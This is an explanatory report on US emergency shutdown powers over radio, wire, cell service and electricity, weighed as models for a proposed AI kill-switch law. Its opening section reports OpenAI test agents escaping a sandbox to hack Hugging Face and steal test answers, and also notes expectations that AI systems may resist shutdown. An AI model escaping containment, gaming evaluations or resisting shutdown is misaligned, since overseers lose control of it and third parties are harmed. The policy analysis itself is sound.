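# Emergency shutdown powers over US communications and electricity, and what they teach for a legal AI kill switch

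## What is an emergency shutdown power, and why is one proposed for AI?

An emergency shutdown power is a legal authority that lets a government official order a private business to stop or limit a service at once, before the usual notice and hearing. US law has long included emergency powers over radio, telephone lines and electricity. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create a shutdown power for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It was introduced two days after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that AI models it was testing had broken into another company's computers.

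### The July 2026 incident

The other company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how good two of its models were at hacking: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. Both worked as agents, meaning they could take a series of actions on a computer rather than only answer questions. The test ran in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no direct route to the internet. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards that keep its models from doing dangerous hacking work, to see their full ability. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of the sandbox and went to Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

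OpenAI gave the dates in a technical report that August. The agents reached the public internet on July 8. Between July 11 and July 13 they got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, because the agents were by then attacking its internal systems. Staff began stopping the tests that day. On July 20, twelve days after the agents first reached the internet, staff worked out the link to Hugging Face and cut the test machines off from outside networks.

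Switching off the models took even longer. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the prototype's model family was shut down, and on July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype. On July 29 it shut down one more version from the same family that was still running.

The damage was modest for an event of this kind. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models on its site. In the following weeks, two other AI developers, Anthropic and Meta, said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

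Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on July 23. In a press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), they argued that no federal rule requires developers of powerful models to keep a working means of stopping them, and that the Hugging Face break-in showed the danger was no longer theoretical. They also cited the June 2026 directive, a Commerce Department letter that led Anthropic to take two models offline for everyone, as a case where the government had to use an export law because it had nothing better. The break-in was an example they used to support the bill, but it didn't give them the idea, since the posted draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach,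 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* noted this sequence.

The breach used as an example may also fall outside the bill's emergency power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply that power only to events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only to companies that offer their systems to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) observed that this breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A supporter could reply that a test stops being structured once the model has left the test environment, but the bill's text leaves this unclear.

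Timing is the bigger difficulty. The break-in at Hugging Face had ended at least a week before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, so no official could have ordered a stop in time. The incident is good evidence that models can act outside their developer's control and that the developer may be slow to notice, but it is weaker evidence for a government power to order a shutdown. The case for such a power rests mostly on a situation that has not happened yet, in which a company knows what its system is doing and cannot or will not stop it.

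In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post, and he wanted the bill passed before the new Congress met in January.

### Why legislatures grant emergency powers

Normally an agency that wants to close a business or take its property has to give notice and hold a hearing first, but in some situations the harm would be done before the hearing began. For example, an agency may seize and destroy contaminated food and hear objections afterward. LSU Law's *Emergency Decisionmaking* calls this pattern "action first, review later". The U.S. Supreme Court approved it in 1981 in *Hodel*, a dispute over a law that let federal officials order a surface coal mine to stop work immediately. The Court held that officials may act without a prior hearing when the situation calls for swift action, even at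 serious cost to an owner.

An emergency power lets an official act quickly by postponing notice, hearing and review. If the official is wrong, the business and its customers suffer the consequences before anyone has checked the facts.

Legislatures accept this because they are slow to act. Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* that existing law may not be enough for a crisis nobody expected, and that Congress, with two chambers and a habit of deliberation, cannot always fill the gap in time. Congress therefore gives the President additional legal authority in advance, on the understanding that it lasts only until the emergency passes or Congress can act.

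Congress has given Presidents emergency powers since the country's early years. In 1792, when farmers in several states were resisting a federal tax on whiskey, it let the President call out the militia against insurrections, but only after a public proclamation warning the rebels to stop. George Washington issued one in August 1794, waited, and then sent the troops. By 1973, a Senate committee had counted about 470 provisions of federal law that gave the executive extraordinary authority in a national emergency, most of them unusable until a President declared one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2019), which also describes the 1792 law. In 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, which sets rules for such declarations. But a staff memo for the U.S. House of Representatives' 2023 hearing *Never-Ending Emergencies* notes that many emergency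 powers aren't covered by that act. Each of those has its own definition of an emergency, and some don't require a presidential declaration.

An emergency is hard to define. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a sudden condition that threatens life or well-being and demands an immediate response. It also includes perception, meaning that someone has to decide that the condition exists. Often the official who decides this is the same one who may then use the power. Because nobody can foresee the next crisis in detail, drafters are tempted to define emergencies loosely, which gives that official even more discretion.

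Any emergency power, old or new, has seven parts that its drafters either settle or leave open.

| Part | What drafters have to settle |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The event or finding that must exist before an official may issue an order |
| Decision-maker | Which official decides, and whom that official must consult |
| Permitted actions | What the order may demand, from a partial limit to a complete stop |
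| Process for those affected | What notice, hearing and court review people get, and how soon |
| Duration | When the order ends, and what it takes to renew it |
| Cost | Who pays for the losses that the order causes |
| Outside oversight | What Congress, the courts and the public learn, and what they can do about it |

The 1792 law roughly settled the first four. In an insurrection, the President could call out the militia after first issuing a warning. The Economic Stabilization Act of 1970 is a clearer example for duration. It let the President control wages and prices, and it expired automatically in 1974.

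Strength in one part of a shutdown power can make up for weakness in another. A loosely worded trigger does less harm if every order lapses within days. An order that can run for months needs a much earlier hearing and much more evidence than one that lasts an afternoon.

### How an AI model runs and how people reach it

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through computer chips while a program adjusts billions of numbers, called the model weights. The weights and the software that runs them make up a working model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Running a trained model to produce an answer or an action is called inference. Every answer needs new inference, so a model does nothing once its inference stops.

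A shutdown is usually reversible because the model's weights remain in storage. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated its research prototype, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it, but did not say that it had destroyed it. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under an emergency order to preserve the weights.

Most people use hosted models, which run on servers that the developer or its partners control. When someone types a question into an app, the app sends it over the internet to a data center, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets one piece of software call on another. Chips in the data center run inference, and the answer travels back to the user, who never holds the weights. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Anthropic's models answer customers all over the world while the weights stay on the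 company's servers.

AI developers often run their models in data centers owned by cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power. Amazon, one of the largest, both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. A business may also buy access to a model from the cloud provider rather than the developer, then build its own product with it. A clerk at an insurance firm who uses that product may not know whose model it runs on. A shutdown order to the developer has to take effect everywhere the model runs, and it affects people who have never dealt with the developer.

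The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Each copy then runs on its owner's machines, and the developer cannot shut it down. This is the main worry about open-weight models, and also a reason people want them. Hugging Face used open models of its own to contain the July attack and reconstruct it, and no outside company could have cut off its access to them halfway through.

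### Three meanings of "kill switch"

People use the phrase to mean a technical ability, a company's decision to use it, or a government's legal power to order its use. In much of the argument over the bill, the two sides misunderstand each other because one means the technical ability and the other means the government's power to order its use.

The technical ability to shut down an AI system consists of several controls. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down. A company may have some of these controls and lack others. In June, the government asked Anthropic to cut off only foreign users from its two models. Anthropic could turn the models off worldwide, but it could not cut off foreign users alone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as quoted in Roll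 Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Contracts, as well as statutes, can lead companies to build such controls. TechTarget reported that some business customers already ask AI suppliers to promise something similar in their contracts.

A company that can shut down an AI system may still choose not to. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet when it was not supposed to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the hacking tests, and the staff on call investigated and decided that the run did not need to stop. On July 5, the company took a compromised part of the test environment offline and repaired it, then restarted the tests on July 7. The agents got out again the next day. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led it to act sooner. Because it was already able to stop the run on June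 27, a law requiring only that technical ability would not have changed what happened that day.

A legal power to order a shutdown takes the final decision away from the company. Supporters want it for cases where a developer hesitates because stopping would cost it money or customers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that backs the bill, argues that Congress should settle the question before a crisis forces it to. Governments abroad have grown wary of Washington's power over models that their citizens use, and in July Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

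Even if the bill passes, the kill switch will depend on the cooperation of private companies, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out.

### Why compare AI with communications and electricity

Private companies own most of the country's telephone networks, much of its power supply and its leading AI models. The whole country depends on telephones and electricity, so an order to one company can affect hospitals, banks and police forces that had no part in the emergency. Reliance on AI is newer and less complete, but it is growing.

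The other reason is that these laws are old. Congress wrote the core of its emergency powers over communications in 1934 and over electricity in 1935, and officials have since had to apply that wording to cell phones, the internet and a continental grid, none of which existed at the time. Any AI law written in 2026 will face the same problem, probably sooner. The old statutes are more useful as examples of drafting than as existing authority over AI. When the White House was considering a mandatory government review of new models in May 2026, Lawfare examined the Communications Act of 1934 as a possible legal basis and concluded that courts would probably reject such a stretched reading.

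Neither comparison is exact. Any danger from a telephone network comes from what people do with it, while an AI system can itself be the source of the danger. The bill's sponsors also expect that some AI systems, unlike cell towers, may resist being turned off.

The Energy Secretary's main emergency power is meant to get electricity generated and delivered, and in practice it is often used to order a power plant to keep running. An AI shutdown order would instead stop a service, and its customers may have no alternative.

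## What can the President do to communications networks?

The President's main emergency power over communications comes from Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It lets the President give some messages priority, close radio stations and telephone lines, or put them under government control. Section 706 appears in the U.S. Code as section 606 of title 47, under the heading "War powers of President". Congress last changed its substance in 1951.

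### What Section 706 allows

The priority power in subsection (a) applies only while the country is at war. It lets the President order telephone companies and other carriers to put messages essential to national defense ahead of all others. A carrier that obeys cannot be penalized or held liable for giving that preference. On a busy network, giving some messages priority delays the rest. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, cites this subsection in arguing that Section 706 could do more harm than a simple on-off switch for the internet.

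Subsection (b) makes it a crime in wartime to obstruct interstate or foreign communications by force or threats. It also allows the President to use the armed forces to prevent such obstruction.

The shutdown powers are in subsection (c), for radio, and subsection (d), for wire. The two subsections set different conditions, but under either one the President may suspend or change FCC rules, close a station and have its equipment removed, or let a government department use or control the station.

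| | Radio: subsection (c) | Wire: subsection (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War, a threat of war, "public peril or disaster or other national emergency", or a need to preserve US neutrality | War or a threat of war involving the United States |
| Further finding | The President considers the action necessary for national security or defense | The same |
| End | No end date | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress so resolves |
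| Payment to owners | For government use or control | The same |

After a hurricane, for example, a President could proclaim a disaster and close radio stations if the President also judged this necessary for national security or defense, but the disaster would not give the President power over telephone lines.

The President alone issues the proclamation that triggers either power, and Section 706 does not require the President to notify Congress. The telecommunications lawyer Frederick Joyce points out in JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) that the Act does not define "war" or "national emergency" in a way that would restrain a President.

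The wire power has a firmer time limit, but part of that limit is probably invalid. Subsection (d) lets Congress end the power early by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without sending it to the President. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress cannot change legal rights without sending the measure to the President, who may veto it. Congress would now probably have to pass a law to end the power early, and would need two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

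Under subsection (e), the President decides how much the government owes an owner for using or controlling a station. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75 percent of it and may sue for more. For example, if the President offered a telephone company $1 million, the company could take $750,000 and ask a court for more. The subsection covers only use and control, so an owner whose station the government closes is owed nothing under it. Closing a network may therefore cost the government less than running it.

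Anyone who willfully disobeys an order faces a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A company can be fined up to $5,000. A person who disobeys in order to injure the United States or help a foreign country faces a fine of up to $20,000 and up to 20 years in prison. Congress set these amounts in 1951.

### How Presidents have used these powers

Both shutdown powers go back to the First World War. Opderbeck's 2013 law review article, *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, traces the radio power to the Radio Act of 1912, which President Woodrow Wilson used to place the country's radio stations under the Navy.

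Congress passed a separate resolution for telephones and telegraphs in July 1918. Wilson signed a proclamation six days later, and from midnight on July 31 Postmaster General Albert Burleson controlled every telephone and telegraph system in the country. Customers may have noticed little at first, since the companies kept their names, managers and staff and ran their lines as before unless Burleson ordered otherwise. The companies could also keep paying regular dividends. The resolution and proclamation are in an appendix to the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941).

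Burleson then set new long-distance rates. South Dakota sued to stop telephone companies from charging them inside the state, where state regulators normally approved prices. It argued in part that wartime conditions had never justified the takeover. The companies won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dakota Central Tel. Co. v. South Dakota* (1919). The Court held that the 1918 resolution was within Congress's war power. It declined to examine whether the takeover had been necessary, reasoning that the state was at most accusing the President of misusing a power Congress had given him, which judges could not review.

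The 1918 resolution allowed the President to act "whenever he shall deem it necessary", and subsections (c) and (d) use nearly the same words. A court that followed *Dakota Central* today would ask whether the statute covers an order, but would let the President decide whether the order is necessary. But that case was about telephone prices, and the companies stayed open throughout. An order that stopped millions of people from speaking to each other would raise free speech questions that the Court did not face in 1919.

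Wilson also took over the ocean cables, in a proclamation dated November 2, 1918, nine days before the Armistice. Government control continued after the Armistice because the resolution allowed it to last until ratifications of a peace treaty were exchanged. An emergency power that ends with such a formal act can outlast the danger by months or years.

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the 1918 resolution was no longer in force and the President had emergency power over radio only. The FCC ordered amateur radio operators off the air on December 8. Two days later President Franklin Roosevelt issued Executive Order 8964, which covered the use and control of radio stations and priority for messages. The order stayed in force until 1947. The claim in JURIST's commentary that no President has invoked these powers since 1934 is therefore mistaken.

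In an early opinion, the Department of Justice interpreted the President's power over radio broadly. It reasoned that since he could take over the country's radio stations, he could also take the milder step of censoring them by blocking particular outgoing messages that might harm national security or foreign policy.

The House committee recommended giving the President power over wire communications on December 18, 1941. It reasoned that a single message often traveled partly by wire and partly by radio, so controlling one without the other would achieve little. It also said the military could not stop to negotiate with each of several thousand independent telephone companies. The committee added that no agency planned to take over the communications system in general. Congress enacted the power in January 1942.

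The committee's rewrite of the bill also settled what the six-month limit covers. In the version first introduced, the limit clearly applied only to the suspension of FCC rules. The committee moved it earlier in the sentence, where it also governs closures and takeovers. Congress never made a similar change to the radio subsection. Its only words about time, "for such time as he may see fit", still concern the rules, and it sets no time limit for closing a station.

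In the Cold War, officials worried that Soviet bombers could navigate by American radio signals. In 1951 Congress extended subsection (c) to other transmitting devices that could help an enemy find its way, and that December Executive Order 10312 delegated authority to the FCC. The resulting plan was called CONELRAD, short for Control of Electromagnetic Radiation. In an alert, most stations would go silent. The others would stay available for officials to reach the public, but they would broadcast only on 640 or 1240 kilohertz and take turns on the air so that a bomber could not home in on any one of them. The government never used CONELRAD in a real attack and replaced it in 1963.

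Responsibility for these powers has moved several times since. Executive Order 13618, issued in 2012, gives it to the Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, a White House science adviser. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the Director can act only after the President has issued the proclamation and made the findings that Section 706 requires.

### Does the power reach the internet?

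Whether Section 706 applies to the internet remains unsettled. The argument that it does begins with the section's phrase "any facility or station for wire communication". Most internet traffic travels through cables, and the House committee noted in 1941 that "wire" included cables.

*Not Like an Egyptian*, a 2011 note in the Texas Law Review, adds a constitutional argument that starts from *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court blocked President Harry Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action. Truman had no such authorization, but a President who took over internet cables could cite Section 706. The note concludes that the only obstacle is the need to proclaim a state or threat of war. It considers such a proclamation foreseeable because the Pentagon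 had recently declared that a cyberattack can be an act of war.

This reasoning assumes that Section 706 covers the internet. *Youngstown* helps a President only where Congress has granted the power, and in 1942 Congress was thinking of telephone, telegraph and cable companies.

Opderbeck links the President's emergency powers to net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not interfere with the services and content on their networks. To enforce it, the FCC had to claim wide authority over the internet. Opderbeck warns that this claim might also give the President a wide emergency power, so people who wanted an open internet may have helped to create a kill switch. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's latest net neutrality rules, which weakens this argument. But the President's power to close a wire facility does not depend on the FCC having rules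 for it, so the decision left the question open.

It is also doubtful that anyone could shut down the whole internet, because it has no central control point. *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary by Rep. Eshoo's office of a bill to limit Section 706, accepts this but argues that the lack of a central control point offers little protection. If the President ordered internet service providers to stop operating, their customers would lose access even though the network still existed.

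The distinction between radio and wire is hard to apply to cell phones, because a call goes by radio to a cell tower and then usually continues by cable. According to JURIST's commentary, Section 706 allows the President to shut down every licensed mobile network. If the radio subsection covers cell towers, a national emergency would be enough to close them, while the cables behind them could be closed only under the stricter wartime trigger. The government also has a separate procedure, SOP 303, for shutting down cell service.

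### The "internet kill switch" bills

Senators Jay Rockefeller, a Democrat, and Olympia Snowe, a Republican, introduced the Cybersecurity Act in April 2009. The bill would have let the President declare a cybersecurity emergency and then order internet traffic restricted or cut off at compromised networks in government and critical infrastructure, which means systems the country depends on, such as the power grid. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the bill gave the government "extraordinary power" over private internet services, according to Internet News' *Groups Warn New Cybersecurity Bill Oversteps*.

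Scientific American's *Conspiracy theory* replied that the bill would not have let the President stop all internet traffic. That was correct, but the President would still have decided what counted as a cybersecurity emergency. A revised draft that August (U.S. Senate, 2009) referred to "an immediate threat to strategic national interests", which is hardly more precise.

The sponsors dropped the shutdown provision when they brought the bill back in March 2010, as Dark Reading's *Latest Version Of Cybersecurity Act Lessens Presidential Power* reported. The President could still have declared an emergency, but the declaration would have activated response plans that government and industry had written together.

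In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced a rival bill, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which would have let the President order emergency measures for critical infrastructure during a severe cyberattack. The Department of Homeland Security doubted that a new power was necessary. Reitinger (2010), in *Statement for the Record*, told the senators on the department's behalf that Section 706 and other laws "already address Presidential emergency authorities". He asked Congress to adjust the old law where necessary instead of passing an overlapping one.

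Collins challenged this at the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Cyber Security--2010* (2011). She pointed out that the wire power requires a war or a threat of war, while a serious attack on a power company might be neither. She asked whether any legal research, FCC opinion or court decision showed that Section 706 could be used below that threshold. Reitinger cited none. He called the section "hoary", said the President also had other authorities, and conceded that many legal questions were still unanswered.

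The sponsors then argued that their bill would make a shutdown less likely. In the committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010), a fact sheet, they described Section 706 as "nearly unchecked authority" and listed the limits in their own bill:

- Emergency measures would last 30 days at a time, and no more than 120 days in total without approval from Congress.
- The President would have to use the "least disruptive means feasible".
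- Companies could propose other ways to meet the threat.
- The President would have to notify Congress in advance or, failing that, as soon as possible.

In his committee remarks on *S. 3480, the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act*, Lieberman compared the new power to a scalpel and Section 706 to a sledgehammer. He said only that the President could "arguably" shut down much of the country's communications under the existing law.

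According to the committee's report on the bill, which Opderbeck quotes, Section 706 let the President shut down an entire communications network. The committee was less sure that it let the President order something smaller, such as blocking one piece of malicious code, or give any order to a company outside communications, such as one running a power plant. In its old opinion on radio, the Justice Department had found no such difficulty with smaller steps.

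The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) worried that the bill's emergency powers could "include authority to shut down or limit Internet traffic on private systems", as quoted in CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010). In a letter published by CDT (2010), a coalition of privacy and civil rights groups asked for changes to protect free speech and privacy. One day later, CDT wrote that an amended version was better in several respects. The committee approved that version unanimously.

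Each side had a point about the 2010 bill. Its emergency measures would have lapsed after 30 days unless the President renewed them, and the President would have had to choose the mildest measure. Section 706 does not require this, and it lets a wire shutdown last until six months after the war or threat has ended. But the bill also covered banks and power companies, which Section 706 does not. And because the bill left Section 706 in place, a President who wanted to avoid the new limits could still have tried to use it instead.

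In January 2011 Egypt's government cut off internet access during mass protests, and the "kill switch" label became much harder for the bill's sponsors to escape. The three senators introduced a new version the next month, the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act. Collins explained the changes in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2011). Companies could challenge in court the government's decision to label a system critical. The bill also barred the President and all other federal officials from shutting down the internet, even if Section 706 allowed it, but did not specify whether cutting off one provider or one city would count as a shutdown.

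None of these bills became law. By 2012 the senators had dropped the express emergency power and were working on a bill based on cooperation between government and industry. Opderbeck calls the removal "something of a ruse", because many policymakers by then assumed that Section 706 already gave the President sweeping power over the internet.

### Attempts to limit Section 706

In 2020 members of Congress from both parties sought to change Section 706. Representative Tulsi Gabbard, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act, H.R. 8336. Gigafact, a fact-checking site, reported that Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, and a bipartisan group of senators had introduced a bill to amend the law. Jessica Rosenworcel, a member of the FCC, had warned that a President could use the 1942 wording to shut down internet access (Next TV, *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential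 Ability to Shut Down the Internet*).

Representative Anna Eshoo's bill, the Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act, would have kept the power but limited it. The President could act only against an imminent and specific threat to human life or national security, and would have to notify congressional leaders within 12 hours. The order would lapse 48 hours after that notice unless three-fifths of each house approved it, including at least a quarter of the minority party. The government would have to compensate the companies and their customers.

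Under Section 706, a shutdown can last for months or years without a vote in Congress. Under Eshoo's bill, a shutdown order would have ended unless Congress voted within two days to continue it. Congress might be unable to vote that quickly after a real attack, especially one that disrupted its own communications, so the bill let congressional leaders agree to extend the deadline.

Congress passed none of these proposals. In December 2025 JURIST's commentary again called for checks on the power. It also warned that a President could use the power without a formal order, by threatening to shut down mobile companies' networks if they carried a broadcaster's critical reports. The companies might give in, and there would be no proclamation to challenge.

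### Why the wording aged badly

Section 706 uses the terms "radio" and "wire", which made sense in 1942, but most messages now use both. The terms are too broad for some purposes and too narrow for others. The section may allow a President to close an entire telephone network, but Lieberman saw nothing in it that would let anyone order a software fix for the electric grid. He also feared that lawyers would be arguing over the President's authority as an attack was about to begin.

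More technical detail would not have solved the problem. The 1951 amendment covers devices that emit radiation between 10 kilocycles and 100,000 megacycles and could guide a navigator from more than five miles away. This carefully described what a bomber crew could use at the time, but it is of little help with a cyberattack.

The Lieberman bills covered systems whose disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe. The Department of Homeland Security measured catastrophe by factors such as more than 2,500 prompt deaths or more than $25 billion in first-year economic damage. A definition based on harm can stay the same when the technology changes, but officials have to estimate the deaths and losses before they happen.

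## What happened when cell service was cut off on purpose?

US officials cut off cell service in New York in July 2005 and in San Francisco in August 2011. Neither involved a presidential proclamation under Section 706. After the New York cutoff, the federal government wrote a shutdown procedure and kept most of it secret. California began requiring a judge's approval for shutdowns after the one in San Francisco.

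### The New York tunnels and SOP 303

In July 2005 bombers attacked London's transport system. US authorities suspected that similar attacks might follow in the tunnels leading into New York City, so they shut off cell service in the Lincoln, Holland, Queens and Brooklyn Battery tunnels without warning the phone companies or the public. According to *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, a summary by NSTAC, the telecommunications committee that advises the President, the cutoff created disorder for government and industry just when people most needed to communicate.

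Commuters and transit workers also lost access to 911, according to *Reply Brief*, which Rotenberg, Butler and Tran filed in a later lawsuit over the federal procedure. The brief says the cutoff happened in the subway in 2004, so its details may be unreliable.

The committee set up a task force that August. In January 2006 it recommended a simple process that would let the government "speak with one voice" and give phone companies decisions they could trust to be genuine. The National Communications System, a federal office for emergency communications, approved SOP 303 on March 9, 2006. NSTAC describes four steps:

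1. A state's homeland security adviser, that adviser's designee, or the operations center of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) decides that service should stop and makes a request.
2. The National Coordinating Center, a DHS office that deals with phone companies, confirms that the request is authentic. It also asks the requester a series of questions to determine whether the shutdown is necessary.
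3. The center notifies the carriers in the affected area of the decision.
4. Once the center determines that the shutdown is no longer needed, it starts a similar process to restore service.

A shutdown may cover a single tunnel or bridge, or an entire metropolitan area.

The main improvement on 2005 is that carriers hear from one office, which has checked who is asking. Without that check, anyone who could pass for an official might cut off a city's phones. The requester makes the decision, but the center asks questions meant to establish whether the shutdown is necessary, and the summary does not explain who has the final say if the answers are unconvincing. None of the four steps involves a judge, limits how long a shutdown can last or provides for warning the public.

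SOP 303 also depends on the carriers' cooperation. DHS called it a "unified voluntary process" in a sworn declaration, which federal appeals judge Rogers (2015) quoted in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. A phone company could therefore refuse in principle, though few would want to during a bomb threat.

There is no publicly confirmed case of officials using SOP 303. Early reports that DHS had used it to shut down networks after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing were false, according to VICE's *Homeland Security Must Disclose When It Can Shut Down Cell Phone Networks*.

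### BART cuts off its own stations

The San Francisco shutdown bypassed SOP 303. Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) is the public rail system that serves San Francisco and its suburbs. On July 3, 2011, a BART police officer shot and killed Charles Hill, a homeless man who the officer said had attacked with a knife. A protest on July 11 disrupted several stations, but nobody was injured. Protesters planned another for August 11. That day, BART cut off all cell service inside four stations for three hours, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that later sued DHS over SOP 303.

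BART first said it had asked the phone companies to cut service. A few hours later, it changed its statement to say it had cut service itself, as Computerwoche's *Bay Area Transit Police Cut Mobile Service to Thwart Protest* (2011) reported. No outside company had to agree, so nobody outside BART had a chance to question the decision. DHS later told the Supreme Court that BART had acted outside SOP 303, according to Rotenberg and colleagues.

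BART (2011) said in a public statement that organizers had announced they would use mobile devices to coordinate the disruption and to report the location and number of BART police. It feared that a disturbance at rush hour would overcrowd the platforms and endanger passengers, staff and demonstrators. In a letter to customers, it went further and described an "imminent threat of unlawful and dangerous activities" (quoted in Progressive Railroading, 2011).

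Crowding on a train platform is dangerous, and the July protest had already disrupted stations. But it is hard to tell whether the cutoff prevented anything. EPIC says the August protest was cut short, while *To silence protesters, BART pulls plug on cell phone antennas*, a San Francisco Bay View article hostile to BART, reported that it never took place. The article also quoted a BART police lieutenant who called disabling the antennas "a great tool".

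The cutoff affected every passenger on those platforms, including those not involved in the protest. One rider told reporters that cutting off 911 was "extremely irresponsible". BART replied that service had continued outside the stations and that it had numerous police officers on hand. A passenger who fell ill with no officer nearby would first have had to find one.

Civil liberties groups objected to the BART shutdown on free speech grounds. Ozer (2011) wrote in *No More Cell Phone Censorship on BART*, published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California, that BART was the first US government agency known to have blocked cell service to disrupt a political protest. The New York shutdown six years earlier was meant to prevent bombings.

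BART replied that it had not affected anyone's right to protest lawfully. It allowed only employees and ticketed passengers into the paid areas and onto the platforms, and it argued that the First Amendment gave no one a right to demonstrate there. It added that the cutoff had prevented people from coordinating illegal activity.

That is a reasonable argument for keeping a demonstration off a platform but a weaker one for cutting off phones, because a passenger who may be barred from holding a rally there may still be free to call a friend, a lawyer or a newspaper. BART blocked all of those calls to stop some messages between organizers.

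BART's directors agreed that the agency should reserve cutoffs for the most extreme emergencies, but were reportedly divided over whether August 11 had been one, according to *Calling All Protestors* (2011), an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A spokesperson gave terrorism as a clear example. In December 2011 BART adopted a policy on interruptions, which it announced under the headline "Extraordinary circumstances only for cell phone interruptions". The policy applied only to BART, so other transit agencies and police forces still had no common rule.

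### The FCC asks questions

Within days, on August 15, a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) spokesperson said the agency was collecting information about what BART had done, according to Zeman (2011), in *FCC to Investigate BART Wireless Shutdown*. When BART adopted its policy, FCC chairman Julius Genachowski said that any interruption of service "must clear a high substantive and procedural bar".

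The FCC opened a formal inquiry on March 1, 2012, with *Commission Seeks Comment on Certain Wireless Service Interruptions* (2012). By then about 70 percent of 911 calls came from wireless phones, so a shutdown order meant to protect the public could also stop people from calling for help. The FCC asked whether carriers could block ordinary calls, texts and data while letting 911 calls through, and whether such a partial shutdown would still achieve its purpose. It asked the same about priority calls between officials and about emergency alerts to the public.

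The FCC also asked which officials should be able to request a shutdown, who should review it and how quickly, and who could demand that service be restored. It asked whether officials should have to consider milder measures first. Seven months after BART had carried out its shutdown, the FCC was also asking what power it had to approve or forbid one.

The FCC did not invite comment on the details of SOP 303, the one national procedure for shutdowns, which left a large gap in its inquiry. The inquiry also left out signal jamming, which federal law already prohibits in most cases.

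In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Wireless Shutdown Comments* (2012), eight advocacy groups jointly argued that shutdowns threaten public safety whether a government orders them or a private company carries them out voluntarily. They also argued that the FCC had broad authority to prevent interruptions by private companies.

The FCC does not appear to have issued any rule or guidance as a result of this inquiry. In December 2015, Rotenberg and colleagues argued that the FCC considered interruptions dangerous, but they cited FCC warnings about illegal jammers rather than a decision from the inquiry.

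### The lawsuit over SOP 303

In July 2012, EPIC asked DHS for the full text of SOP 303, including the questions the coordinating center asks before a shutdown. It filed the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone obtain federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. DHS replied that it could not find the record, although the procedure's existence was public knowledge. EPIC appealed within the agency and then sued in February 2013. DHS searched again and found the document. In June it released a copy that withheld all but four sentences of the substance.

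DHS relied on two exemptions for law enforcement records. Exemption 7(E) protects techniques used in investigations and prosecutions. Exemption 7(F) protects records whose release could reasonably be expected to endanger "the life or physical safety of any individual".

SOP 303 contains the methods officials use to prove who they are. DHS warned that someone who learned those methods could impersonate an official and interfere with a shutdown or get service switched back on. A bomber could then use the network to set off a device and hurt people nearby.

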